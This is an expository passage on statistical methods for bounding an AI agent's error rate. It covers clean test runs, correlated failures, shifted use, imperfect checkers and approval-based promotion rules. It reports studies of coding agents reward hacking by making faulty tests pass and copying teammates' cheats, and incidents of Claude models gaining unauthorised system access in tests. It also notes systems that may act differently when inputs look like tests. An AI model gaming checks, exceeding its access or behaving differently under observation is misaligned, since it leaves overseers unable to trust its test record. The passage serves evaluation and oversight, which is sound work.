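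One failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the share of such campaigns that would succeed, and ten give 25.9 percent. A single campaign can still be strong evidence about whether the system is safe. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, supposing that a campaign would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If an unsafe model made serious errors on 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 percent, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence.

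If the campaign would break 85 percent of acceptable models too, even five failed campaigns give a ratio of only 0.13. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, so a high attack success rate alone proves little. To estimate the rate against unsafe models, testers have to run the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often the procedure succeeds against them.

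### Failures that follow failures

Software can also fail in runs, for example when one failure leaves it in a corrupted state. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which the result of each test depends on the one before. The long-run failure rate is *p*, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability *λ*. The chance that *n* tests are all clean is

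(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*n*−1)

If *λ* equals *p*, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a small *p*, each test after the first counts as only 1 − *λ* of an independent test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests if they are independent, 60,000 if *λ* is 0.5, and 300,000 if *λ* is 0.9, when failures come in runs of ten on average. If *λ* is 1, no number of clean tests is enough, because the system either fails every test or passes every test, and one with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 passes them all with a probability of about 0.9999.

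An assessor doesn't usually know *λ*, so Salako and Zhao ask for a few beliefs, such as a 5 percent chance that the tests are positively correlated. They then look for the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the system. Their example is a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors used for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. As clean tests accumulate, confidence that the system meets the target at first grows almost as it would with independent tests, then grows more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero.

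The decline happens because a very long clean record is surprising for any system that can fail independently, even a very reliable one. The record is much less surprising if the results are perfectly correlated, so a small initial doubt about independence grows. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao calculate bounds after 100,000 clean tests for a system that can't be free of faults. With independent tests, the 99 percent bound is 1 failure in about 21,000. If the assessor assigns a prior probability of 0.35 percent to positive correlation, the bound is 1 in 10.

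If the software may contain no faults at all, confidence doesn't collapse, because a perfect system explains a clean record as well as perfect correlation does. But an assessor who starts with 70 percent confidence in perfection and a 5 percent belief in positive correlation can never get beyond about 93 percent confidence in this worst case. To reach 99 percent, the same assessor would have to start with a belief in positive correlation below about 0.7 percent.

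Correlation therefore doesn't multiply the number of tests by a single factor. If *λ* is known, the factor is about 1/(1 − *λ*), but if *λ* is in doubt, the required confidence may be impossible to reach. These results describe the worst prior that the stated beliefs allow, and few people would believe that a refund agent either fails every time or never fails. A few failures followed by many successes can even leave the assessor more confident than a clean record would, because they rule out perfect correlation. An assessor who has seen no such failures needs other evidence against perfect correlation, since more clean tests of the same kind can't provide any.

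### Copies that share a cause

Running thousands of copies of the same model doesn't by itself make the cases dependent. If each of 300 copies handles one randomly chosen refund, the test is as informative as one copy handling all 300. But the copies share every weakness, so a new order form that causes errors in one will cause errors in all of them on the same day.

A shared cause can also make a huge denominator meaningless. After Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all of which it already knew about. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations that a single outside partner had built. The rate in those evaluations must be far higher than the overall rate of about one incident in 120 million transcripts, and the other transcripts provide little evidence about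 it.

Errors can also spread when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

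Vaid found that 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Treating that difference as a rough correlation of 0.9 gives a team of 16 a design effect of 14.5, so the team provides about as much information as one independent agent.

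Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated as well. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 percent.

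Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12 percent.

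Vaid reports no cheating among 3,055 agents on a second problem, but counts an agent again in every round, so there were fewer than 800 agents over four rounds. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.1 percent for 3,055 clean trials, yet the same model cheated in up to 30 percent of cases on the other problem. Because all 3,055 results come from one problem, they are close to a single case for a claim about programming problems in general.

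The experiments with planted records show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating, because Vaid changed only what the agents saw. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task contained a faulty test, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

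A shop that tests its refund agents one at a time learns how often an agent makes the first error. If the agents will share a log of past refunds, the shop also needs to know what they do once the log contains an error. The natural trial is then a run by the whole team, starting from an empty log, so 300 refunds by one team count as one trial.

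## Untested conditions and unnoticed errors

Adding varied cases to a test makes up for correlation between them, but not for leaving out a kind of case altogether or for a checker that overlooks errors. Salako and Zhao mention both problems as pessimistic explanations for a long run of successes, since the testers may never produce the inputs on which the software fails, and the checker may not report the failures that do occur. The rule of three assumes that neither problem occurs. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) point out in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related systems, makes the same two assumptions when it bounds a failure rate by statistical testing.

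### When real use differs from the test

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 refunds in dollars without a serious error, and the shop then starts selling to Japan. Prices in yen have no decimal places, so an agent that treats the last two digits as cents would get every yen refund wrong. This fault would not show up in the 300 refunds in dollars. If half of the shop's refunds were then in yen, the error rate would be at least 50 percent.

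Kaur states that an error may occur only in a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A clean test therefore puts no upper limit on the error rate in real use without a further assumption linking test requests to real ones. Doctors face the same difficulty, because many randomised trials exclude the patients whom a treatment is most likely to harm. Loke and colleagues consider it generally inappropriate to extend the results of such trials to a wider population that includes people who have other illnesses or take other medicines.

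One usable assumption limits the share of real use that lies outside the test. If that share is *w*, and we suppose the worst about it, the upper bound is

(1 − *w*) × 3/*n* + *w*

The first term is the ordinary bound for the kinds of case in the test. The second comes from assuming that the agent gets all cases of other kinds wrong.

| Share outside the test (*w*) | 300 clean cases | 3,000 clean cases | 30,000 clean cases |
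|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.01% |

If 1 percent of real refunds are of an untested kind, the bound stays above 1 percent no matter how many cases are tested. A smaller untested share still means a longer test. If that share, *w*, is 0.5 percent, it takes about 600 clean cases instead of 300 to bring the bound down to 1 percent.

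The worst case is often too pessimistic, since an agent that handles dollars well probably gets some yen refunds right. If the shop has good reason to think that the agent gets at most a tenth of the untested cases wrong, the last term shrinks to *w*/10. The shop needs evidence other than the clean record to support that limit. It may be easier to send untested kinds of refund to an employee, which makes *w* zero for the agent's own work, provided the shop can reliably recognise them first.

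### When the proportions change

The test may include every kind of case but in the wrong proportions. Suppose 9 of the 300 refunds, or 3 percent, went to gift cards, and in December gift cards account for 15 percent. Write *B* for the largest ratio between a kind's share of real use and its share of the test. Here *B* is 5, and the upper bound becomes

3*B*/*n*

or 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

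If we expect about three errors in the test, there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none. In the worst case, all three expected errors are in gift-card refunds, which are about to become more common. Three errors among the test's nine gift-card refunds is a rate of one in three. If 15 percent of December's refunds go to gift cards, 5 percent of all December refunds go wrong. The 300 test cases are therefore worth only 300/*B*, or 60, cases from the December mix.

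Bishop and Povyakalo derived this bound for systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. In their example, 3,000 clean tests cover five kinds of emergency and give a 95 percent bound of 0.1 percent. One kind has only six tests, or 0.2 percent of the total. If it makes up 10.2 percent of real emergencies, *B* is 51 and the formula gives a bound of 5.1 percent. The exact bound is 4.0 percent, because the approximation overshoots for a group of six, but it is still forty times the original bound.

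Adding 300 tests of that kind cuts the worst case to about 0.23 percent. The worst case stays above 0.1 percent because another kind, with 234 tests, could also turn out ten percentage points more common than expected. Adding 300 tests of each of the five kinds keeps the bound at 0.1 percent whichever one grows by that amount. Protecting against small changes takes fewer tests. Giving 50 very rare kinds at least five tests each adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a 0.1 percent bound at 99 percent confidence, and the bound then holds if any of those kinds makes up as much as about 0.1 percent of real use.

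A shop that can't predict its mix at all can test by subgroup. Each kind of refund then needs about

3 × (largest plausible share of use) / (tolerated rate)

clean cases. With five kinds, any of which might make up half of all refunds, a tolerated rate of 1 percent takes 150 clean cases of each, or 750 in total. With 300 of each, the bound is 1 percent for every possible mix of the five.

The weak point of both formulas is that somebody has to divide the cases into kinds and may miss some. For example, gift-card refunds may look like one kind until a customer with an expired card asks for one. A missed kind has no tests, so it belongs in *w*, but whoever calculates *w* will leave it out.

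### Benchmarks and live traffic

Kaur measured how far public safety tests are from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench, HarmBench (a similar suite of 400 prompts) and 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored similarity in two ways, one based on the words in each prompt and the other on a neural network's numerical representation of each sentence. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries. On two further measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary use, so passing both is a poor substitute for testing on real requests.

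LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, but real traffic also includes deliberate attacks. Kaur acknowledges that a benchmark of harmful requests could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. No one can convert a similarity score into a value for *w* or *B* either, because a request can look unlike every test prompt and still be easy to handle. A bound on harmful answers from such a benchmark may even be too high for ordinary users, who seldom ask for anything harmful.

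A shop with its own traffic can avoid most of this by drawing its test cases at random from the requests that customers send. A random sample represents every kind of request in proportion, including kinds that nobody has thought of, so *w* is zero and *B* is one for the period of the sample. The selection has to be truly random, because the first 300 refunds on a Monday morning, or 300 that the employee had time for, may be easier than the rest.

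A random sample may include too few cases of a rare kind to bound the error rate for that kind. If 0.5 percent of refunds go to customers with two accounts, a sample of 300 has a 22 percent chance of including none of them. The 1 percent bound on refunds overall still holds, but a manager who cares about those customers needs to test extra refunds to them. A bound from a spring sample doesn't cover December, so the shop has to keep sampling as its business changes. If the system acts differently when its inputs look like a test, a clean record doesn't bound its error rate in ordinary use, however the cases are sampled.

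### The detection rate

When a medical study reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen", Loke and colleagues tell reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Investigators who monitor patients actively or go through a checklist find substantially more adverse effects than those who wait for patients to mention them. Some harms also appear late, so a short study can miss them. Similarly, a refund to a closed bank account may look fine for a week before the money comes back, so the shop shouldn't count it as a clean trial on the first day.

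The detection rate, *s*, is the share of serious errors that the checker notices. If the true error rate is *p*, a trial produces a noticed error with probability *sp*, and the chance of a record with no noticed errors is (1 − *sp*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving as before gives the bound

*p* ≈ 3/(*sn*)

With 300 clean refunds, the bound rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent if the employee notices 80 percent of serious errors (*s* = 0.8), and to 3.3 percent if the employee notices 30 percent (*s* = 0.3). A 1 percent bound then takes about 375 clean refunds in the first case and 1,000 in the second. If the employee notices no serious errors (*s* = 0), clean refunds put no bound on the error rate.

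A nuclear protection system is easy to check because it should shut the reactor down in every simulated emergency, and anyone can see whether it did. But an AI agent often produces a document or a program, in which errors may be hard to spot.

### How much checkers miss

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified defects that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when this happened. In the team's earlier interviews, one regular user of AI said they examined its work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. If that is common, *s* falls as a clean record grows. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also reports that people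 overlooked small but consequential errors when they read a log of an agent's steps.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51 percent of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies the typical voter's tendency. Serious errors by a good agent are much rarer than one in ten, so an employee who checks its work may do worse than these students, although a wrong bank account is easier to recognise than an abnormal cell.

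Automatic checkers vary widely in how many errors they catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because some systems caught errors that others missed. When checkers are used to establish a clean record, it is therefore better to investigate every case that any checker flags than to go by majority vote. Each false alarm would also have to be investigated, and Litvak didn't measure how many there were.

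All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI judges that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs ranked the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in 50 to 63 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

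When judging a single note, the most accurate of these designs flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of correct ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of an omission. Two other methods first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One caught 24.6 percent of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of correct notes, and the other caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent.

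Human reviewers seem to miss omissions about as often as other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the other errors. In another study they cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4 percent of omissions. In a third, clinicians and an automatic reviewer checked the same AI-written notes, and the clinicians flagged errors in 6.2 percent of them while the software flagged errors in 24.4 percent. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software raised many false alarms, and the observed error rate for these notes differs fourfold depending on the reviewer.

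*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, explains why omissions are so hard to detect. Nothing in a draft points to a precedent it should have cited, so a reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the research. Likewise, a refund agent that ignores a valid request leaves no refund to check. The shop can catch this error only if it draws its trials from the list of requests rather than the refunds.

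The detection rate also depends on how much the reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that contained one wrong figure each. It caught none of the errors when it was allowed no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. These percentages come from only 25 faulty drafts per setting, but the trend is clear. The reviewer also checked less when the experimenters told it that errors were rare.

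The table shows what 300 clean cases would prove if the checker had one of these detection rates.

| Checker | Share of errors noticed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI reviewer of psychology papers (Litvak) | 71% | 1.4% |
| Students, with 10% of cells cancerous (Epping and colleagues) | 49% | 2.0% |
| Better of the two fact-listing methods, omissions only (Fox and colleagues) | 37% | 2.7% |
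| AI reviewer with one lookup (*Counting the Bandages*) | 32% | 3.1% |
| Worst AI reviewer of psychology papers (Litvak) | 30% | 3.3% |

### Planting known errors

None of these figures applies to the employee who checks refunds, so the shop has to measure *s* itself, and it can't do that from ordinary cases. If the agent gets 1 percent of refunds wrong, a second, more careful check of 300 refunds would find about three errors, too few to show what share the employee notices.

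The shop can instead plant errors by changing the account, the amount or the customer in, say, 50 correct refunds and mixing them into the employee's queue without identifying them. It then counts how many the employee catches and makes sure that none of the 50 is paid. If the employee catches 40, the estimate of *s* is 80 percent. The count should cover the whole procedure, so if the employee flags a planted error but a supervisor approves the refund anyway, that counts as a miss.

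The planted errors have to be as hard to notice as real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test with 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, at several levels of severity. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Three of the strongest systems caught 57 to 73 percent of the subtle ones, and two specialised reviewers caught less than 3 percent of all errors in either field. A vendor who plants only glaring mistakes will overestimate *s*. Litvak doesn't know how well the 100 planted errors represent those in real papers.

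Detection rates also differ by kind of error. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes, ranging from 54 percent of faulty cross-references to 67 percent of mathematical mistakes. The average is safe to use only if real errors come in the same mix as the planted ones. If the employee notices 90 percent of wrong amounts but 30 percent of wrong customers, and nobody knows which error the agent tends to make, the cautious choice is to use the lowest rate, 0.3, in the formula.

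Planting many errors can also change how people check. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20 percent of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers also got feedback on images with known answers. When half of those images were cancerous instead of 20 percent, workers missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. So an employee who has just seen 50 planted errors among 100 refunds will probably be more alert than usual, and the measured *s* will be too high for an ordinary week. The shop can plant errors sparingly, or keep planting them at the same rate throughout the test so that the measured *s* describes the checking done during the test.

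Automatic checks need the same treatment. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planted defects in the grading programs of an agent benchmark and ran a suite of checks meant to expose them. The checks missed one defect on all three targets tested. The defect removed a condition that the check relied on, so the check logged the case as "not applicable" instead of as a violation. A program that compares each refund with its order could fail in the same way if the agent enters an order number that doesn't exist. The shop should count only the cases in which the check actually ran, and have someone look at the others.

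### When the detection rate is uncertain

An estimate of *s* from 50 planted errors is uncertain. A simple way to allow for this is to split the 5 percent risk in half. We replace *s* with its lower limit at 97.5 percent confidence, and the 3 in the formula with 3.69, the multiplier for 97.5 percent confidence. For 40 errors caught out of 50, the lower limit is 66 percent, so 300 clean refunds give a bound of 3.69/(0.66 × 300), or 1.9 percent.

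| Planted errors | Bound if the checker catches 80% of them | Bound if the checker catches 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 18% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| *s* known exactly | 1.25% | 3.3% |

Ten planted errors are clearly too few for a poor checker. Going from 10 to 50 helps far more than going from 50 to 200. After that, the shop would do better to add more real cases or get a better checker.

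False alarms make matters worse when a judge's verdicts go straight into the count. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how to certify a system with an imperfect AI judge. If the judge flags a share *s* of faulty outputs and a share *f* of correct ones, a system with the tolerated error rate *t* gets flagged at a rate of

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *t*

Testers estimate *s* and *f* from a small set of human-labelled cases. They then certify the system only if the judge's flag rate on a much larger set is below this value by a margin that reflects the uncertainty in all the estimates. Feng and colleagues show that this can beat using the human-labelled set alone if the judge is good enough. They also find a large gap between every practical method and an ideal one that uses the exact values of *s* and *f*.

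Their main simulation uses a tolerated rate of 25 percent, and rare errors are much harder to test for. Suppose *t* is 1 percent, *s* is 80 percent and *f* is 5 percent. The judge would flag 5.75 percent of the outputs of a system at the limit and 5 percent of the outputs of a flawless one. An estimate of *f* from 1,000 correct outputs has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between those two flag rates, so even a flawless system would fail the test more often than not. For rare errors, having a person investigate every flag works better. If that person reliably dismisses the false alarms, *f* drops to zero, and the shop can go back to the simpler bound with *s*.

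The corrections for a different mix, missed errors and untested cases combine into a single bound:

3*B*/(*sn*) + *w*

If a kind of refund may become twice as common as in the test, the employee notices 80 percent of serious errors, and 1 percent of refunds are of an untested kind, then 300 clean refunds give a bound of 3.5 percent, with 2.5 points from the tested kinds and 1 point from the untested kinds. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the shop has to keep the untested kinds away from the agent and collect 750 clean refunds.

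## Promoting an AI agent after a run of approved actions

A shop with an AI refund agent will usually have an employee approve refunds as they come in, then drop the approval step once enough in a row have gone well, rather than test the agent on a fixed number of cases before relying on it. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells software that controls agents in this way, use the exact form of the rule of three to decide how many approvals are enough.

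An operator sets a tolerated error rate for each class of action. For promotion, the agent needs enough consecutive approvals to bring the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate down to that level. Each class of action on each resource, such as a code repository, has its own count, and one rejection resets that count to zero.

| Class of action | Tolerated rate | Approvals in a row | Average reviews, agent at the tolerated rate | Average reviews, agent at a tenth of it |
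|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files, documentation, tests | 10% | 29 | 202 | 34 |
| Shell commands, boilerplate code | 5% | 59 | 392 | 69 |
| Business logic, dependencies, merges | 2% | 149 | 965 | 174 |
| None (a stricter option) | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | 697 |
| Secrets, deployment, deleting repositories and ten others | 0% | never | – | – |

Taneja and Weber propose this grouping, but their product currently applies one threshold to every class. The 13 classes in the bottom row never qualify, however clean their record, because their actions are irreversible.

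The reset makes promotion slower than the length of the run suggests. Write *q* for the chance that an action is clean, which is 1 − *p*, and *A*(*N*) for the average number of reviews before an agent gets *N* approvals in a row. The agent first has to get *N* − 1 in a row, and then it needs one more review. With probability *p*, that review ends in a rejection and the agent starts again from zero, so

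*A*(*N*) = *A*(*N* − 1) + 1 + *p* × *A*(*N*)

Starting from *A*(0) = 0 and solving for each *N* in turn gives Taneja and Weber's formula:

*A*(*N*) = (1 − *q*^*N*) / ((1 − *q*) × *q*^*N*)

If an agent errs in 10 percent of actions and needs 29 approvals in a row, the chance that any given 29 actions are all approved, *q*^29, is 0.047, and the agent needs 202 reviews on average. Taneja and Weber concede that several hundred reviews are a plausible workload only for frequent actions with small consequences. But their averages, in the fourth column, assume an agent that errs at exactly the tolerated rate, and the rule should usually hold such an agent back. An agent that errs in 1 percent of actions needs only 34 reviews on average.

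### Unlimited attempts

The formula also shows a flaw in the rule. The average is finite for every error rate below 100 percent, so any agent that sometimes gets an action right will eventually get 29 in a row if the shop keeps giving it work. An agent that errs in 10 percent of actions has a 5 percent chance of getting its first 29 right. Its chance of a run of 29 rises to 18 percent within 58 reviews, 35 percent within 100, 63 percent within 200 and 93 percent within 500.

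The 95 percent confidence applies only to the first attempt. By the time such an agent completes its run, it has made about 20 serious errors on average, and none of them count because each one restarted the run. If the shop counted every review, 20 errors in 202 reviews would give an upper bound of 14 percent, well above the 10 percent it tolerates.

An agent that errs 15 percent of the time needs about 740 reviews on average before promotion, and one that errs 20 percent of the time needs about 3,200. The rule therefore delays very bad agents but gives little protection against those just above the tolerated rate. Taneja and Weber warn that an operator with 100 separate counts should expect about five wrong promotions. That figure assumes one attempt per count. If counts can restart, all 100 would end in promotion given enough time.

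### Rules that keep the guarantee

One remedy is for the shop to count every review from the start, including errors, and use a test that allows a few errors, with its size fixed in advance. Taneja and Weber mention a related option, a Bayesian posterior that accounts for a rejection without discarding the earlier record. They prefer the reset for now because anyone can verify it by counting.

The shop can also limit the number of attempts and ask for a longer run. If an agent gets three attempts at 39 approvals in a row, one that errs in 10 percent of actions has a 4.8 percent chance of promotion. One that errs in 1 percent has a 97 percent chance, compared with 75 percent for a single attempt at 29 in a row. However, a good agent that fails all three attempts through bad luck can never be promoted.

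A sequential test lets the shop check the record after every review and continue for as long as it likes. Suppose the tolerated error rate is 10 percent and the shop hopes for an agent that errs in 1 percent of actions. The agent starts with a score of 1. A clean action is 1.1 times as likely (0.99/0.90) from an agent at the hoped-for rate as from one at the tolerated rate, so it multiplies the score by 1.1. An error is one-tenth as likely (0.01/0.10), so it divides the score by ten. The shop promotes the agent when its score reaches 20.

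For an agent that errs in exactly 10 percent of actions, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so its average score stays at 1 however long the test runs and whenever the shop stops it. If more than one in twenty such agents reached a score of 20, and the shop stopped each of their tests there, the average score would be above 1, which is impossible. So the chance that such an agent ever earns promotion is at most 5 percent. For a worse agent, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is smaller.

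An agent with no errors reaches a score of 20 after 32 actions, three more than the fixed test requires. With one error it needs 57 actions, and with two it needs 82. An agent that errs in 1 percent of actions needs about 43 actions on average. The score is the inverse of the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for safety tests, updated after every action. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) applies the same principle to approval decisions in general. Approval is granted when the score reaches 1/κ, where κ is the acceptable risk of a wrong approval.

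In *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, Hryniewicz (2011) describes a factory inspection plan, published by Belyaev in 1975, that needs only a tally. The shop could start with a target of 31 reviews, raise it by 31 after each error, and promote the agent when the total number of reviews reaches the target. By Hryniewicz's equation for this plan, an agent that errs 10 percent of the time has a 4.4 percent chance of ever reaching the target. When the tolerated error rate *p* is small, the starting target has to be about 3.15/*p* instead of 3/*p*, so allowing unlimited attempts requires only about 5 percent more clean cases.

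The table compares the chance that an agent ever earns promotion under each rule, for a tolerated rate of 10 percent:

| Rule | Agent errs in 10% of actions | In 5% | In 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 in a row, one attempt | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 29 in a row, unlimited attempts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 39 in a row, three attempts | 5% | 35% | 97% |
| Target that rises by 31 per error | 4% | 37% | 100% |
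| Score of 20 | 5% | 53% | 100% |

A second boundary lets the shop give up on a bad agent early. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses this kind of sequential test, which Abraham Wald invented in the 1940s, to check whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90 to 80 percent. A test of fixed size takes about 109 trials. The paper reports that the sequential test takes an average of 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so the second figure looks too low, but the sequential test still takes only about half as many trials as the fixed one. The example allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the decline. A shop deciding on promotion would want the stricter limit on the chance of passing a bad agent.

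None of these rules makes up for errors that come in clumps.

### Evidence about the agent or the reviewer

Taneja and Weber raise an objection to their own rule. The count covers actions that a person approved, but promotion removes that person's review. If the reviewer was catching the bad actions, they argue, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent. The operator needs the failure rate without review, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to get it from the count alone.

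The objection depends on whether the log includes rejected actions. Suppose the agent gets 10 percent of refunds wrong and the employee catches nine errors out of ten. If the log leaves out rejected refunds, only 1.1 percent of the refunds in it are wrong, and a run of 29 has a 73 percent chance of containing no errors, mostly because of the employee's checks.

Under Taneja and Weber's rule, however, the count resets whenever the employee rejects a refund, so 29 approvals in a row mean that the employee saw nothing wrong in 29 consecutive proposals. An agent with a 10 percent error rate would get 29 approvals on its first 29 proposals 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent if the employee caught every error. The objection still applies to errors the employee misses, and the shop can measure how often that happens by planting errors.

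The objection is stronger when reviewers correct proposals before approving them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after fixing its time window or its target. The approval rate is 100 percent, yet the agent would repeat these errors if it worked alone. Jarmak therefore wants a record of the reviewer's changes and of proposals that were rejected or timed out. In the refund case, a correction to the amount or the account should count as a serious error.

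The objection also holds when people choose what to delegate. If the employee deals with difficult customers personally and leaves the rest to the agent, the run contains only easy refunds. After promotion, the agent may get the difficult ones too. An employee's comments can also guide the agent through the next few refunds, and those comments stop when the review ends. Jarmak observes that a record built with one reviewer measures the agent and reviewer together as much as it measures the agent.

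A reviewer who stops paying attention also produces a clean run. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an earlier proposal, bases promotion on the share of an agent's outputs that people correct. That share must be below a limit and lower than it was three test periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. The paper warns that few corrections may mean a careless reviewer, and recommends planting errors from time to time. Under its formula, though, an agent that never needs a correction never qualifies, because its share can't fall below zero.

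Blind scoring avoids most of these problems. The agent decides on each refund request while the employee handles the same request as usual. Nobody sees the agent's decision at this stage, and no refund is paid because of it. Where the two decisions differ, a reviewer who doesn't know which one is the agent's finds the right answer. The reviewer also checks a random sample of the cases where the agent and employee agree, since both may have made the same mistake. Lonkar recommends starting any release of document-reading software with a similar stage, called shadow mode, in which the software's output affects nothing.

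Blind scoring covers every request, including the difficult ones, measures what the agent does without help, and stops the agent's answer from influencing the employee. Jarmak cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, which tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as having them answer first. These measures reduced overreliance on the AI, while explanations did not, but participants liked the most effective measures least.

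The main drawback is that the employee still does all the work. Blind scoring also suits single decisions better than long tasks, in which each step depends on what the previous one changed. An agent that edits a database, for example, needs a copy of the database to work on.

### Automating only some cases

A shop can let the agent handle only the refunds where some signal suggests that the agent is right, and send the rest to the employee. The signal may be the agent's stated confidence or a score from a second model. It doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the shop tests the error rate among the refunds the agent handles.

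Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tried this on questions about companies' financial reports. One model answered each question, and a second model scored the answer and gave feedback, for up to ten rounds. After ten rounds, 11 percent of the answers were still wrong, above the tolerated 5 percent. They tested 30 rules for releasing an answer, each combining one of three score thresholds with one of ten limits on the number of rounds. They ran the tests on answers already marked right or wrong, with a correction that keeps the chance of approving any bad rule below 10 percent.

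The method released an average of 2.5 percent of answers without review when it had 1,000 marked answers, and 24.2 percent when it had 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. The average for 1,000 is low because the method approved a rule in only 3 of 30 repetitions and sent everything to human experts in the other 27. With 5,000, it chose the same rule in 29 of 30 repetitions. That rule released an answer only if the answer got the maximum score within ten rounds.

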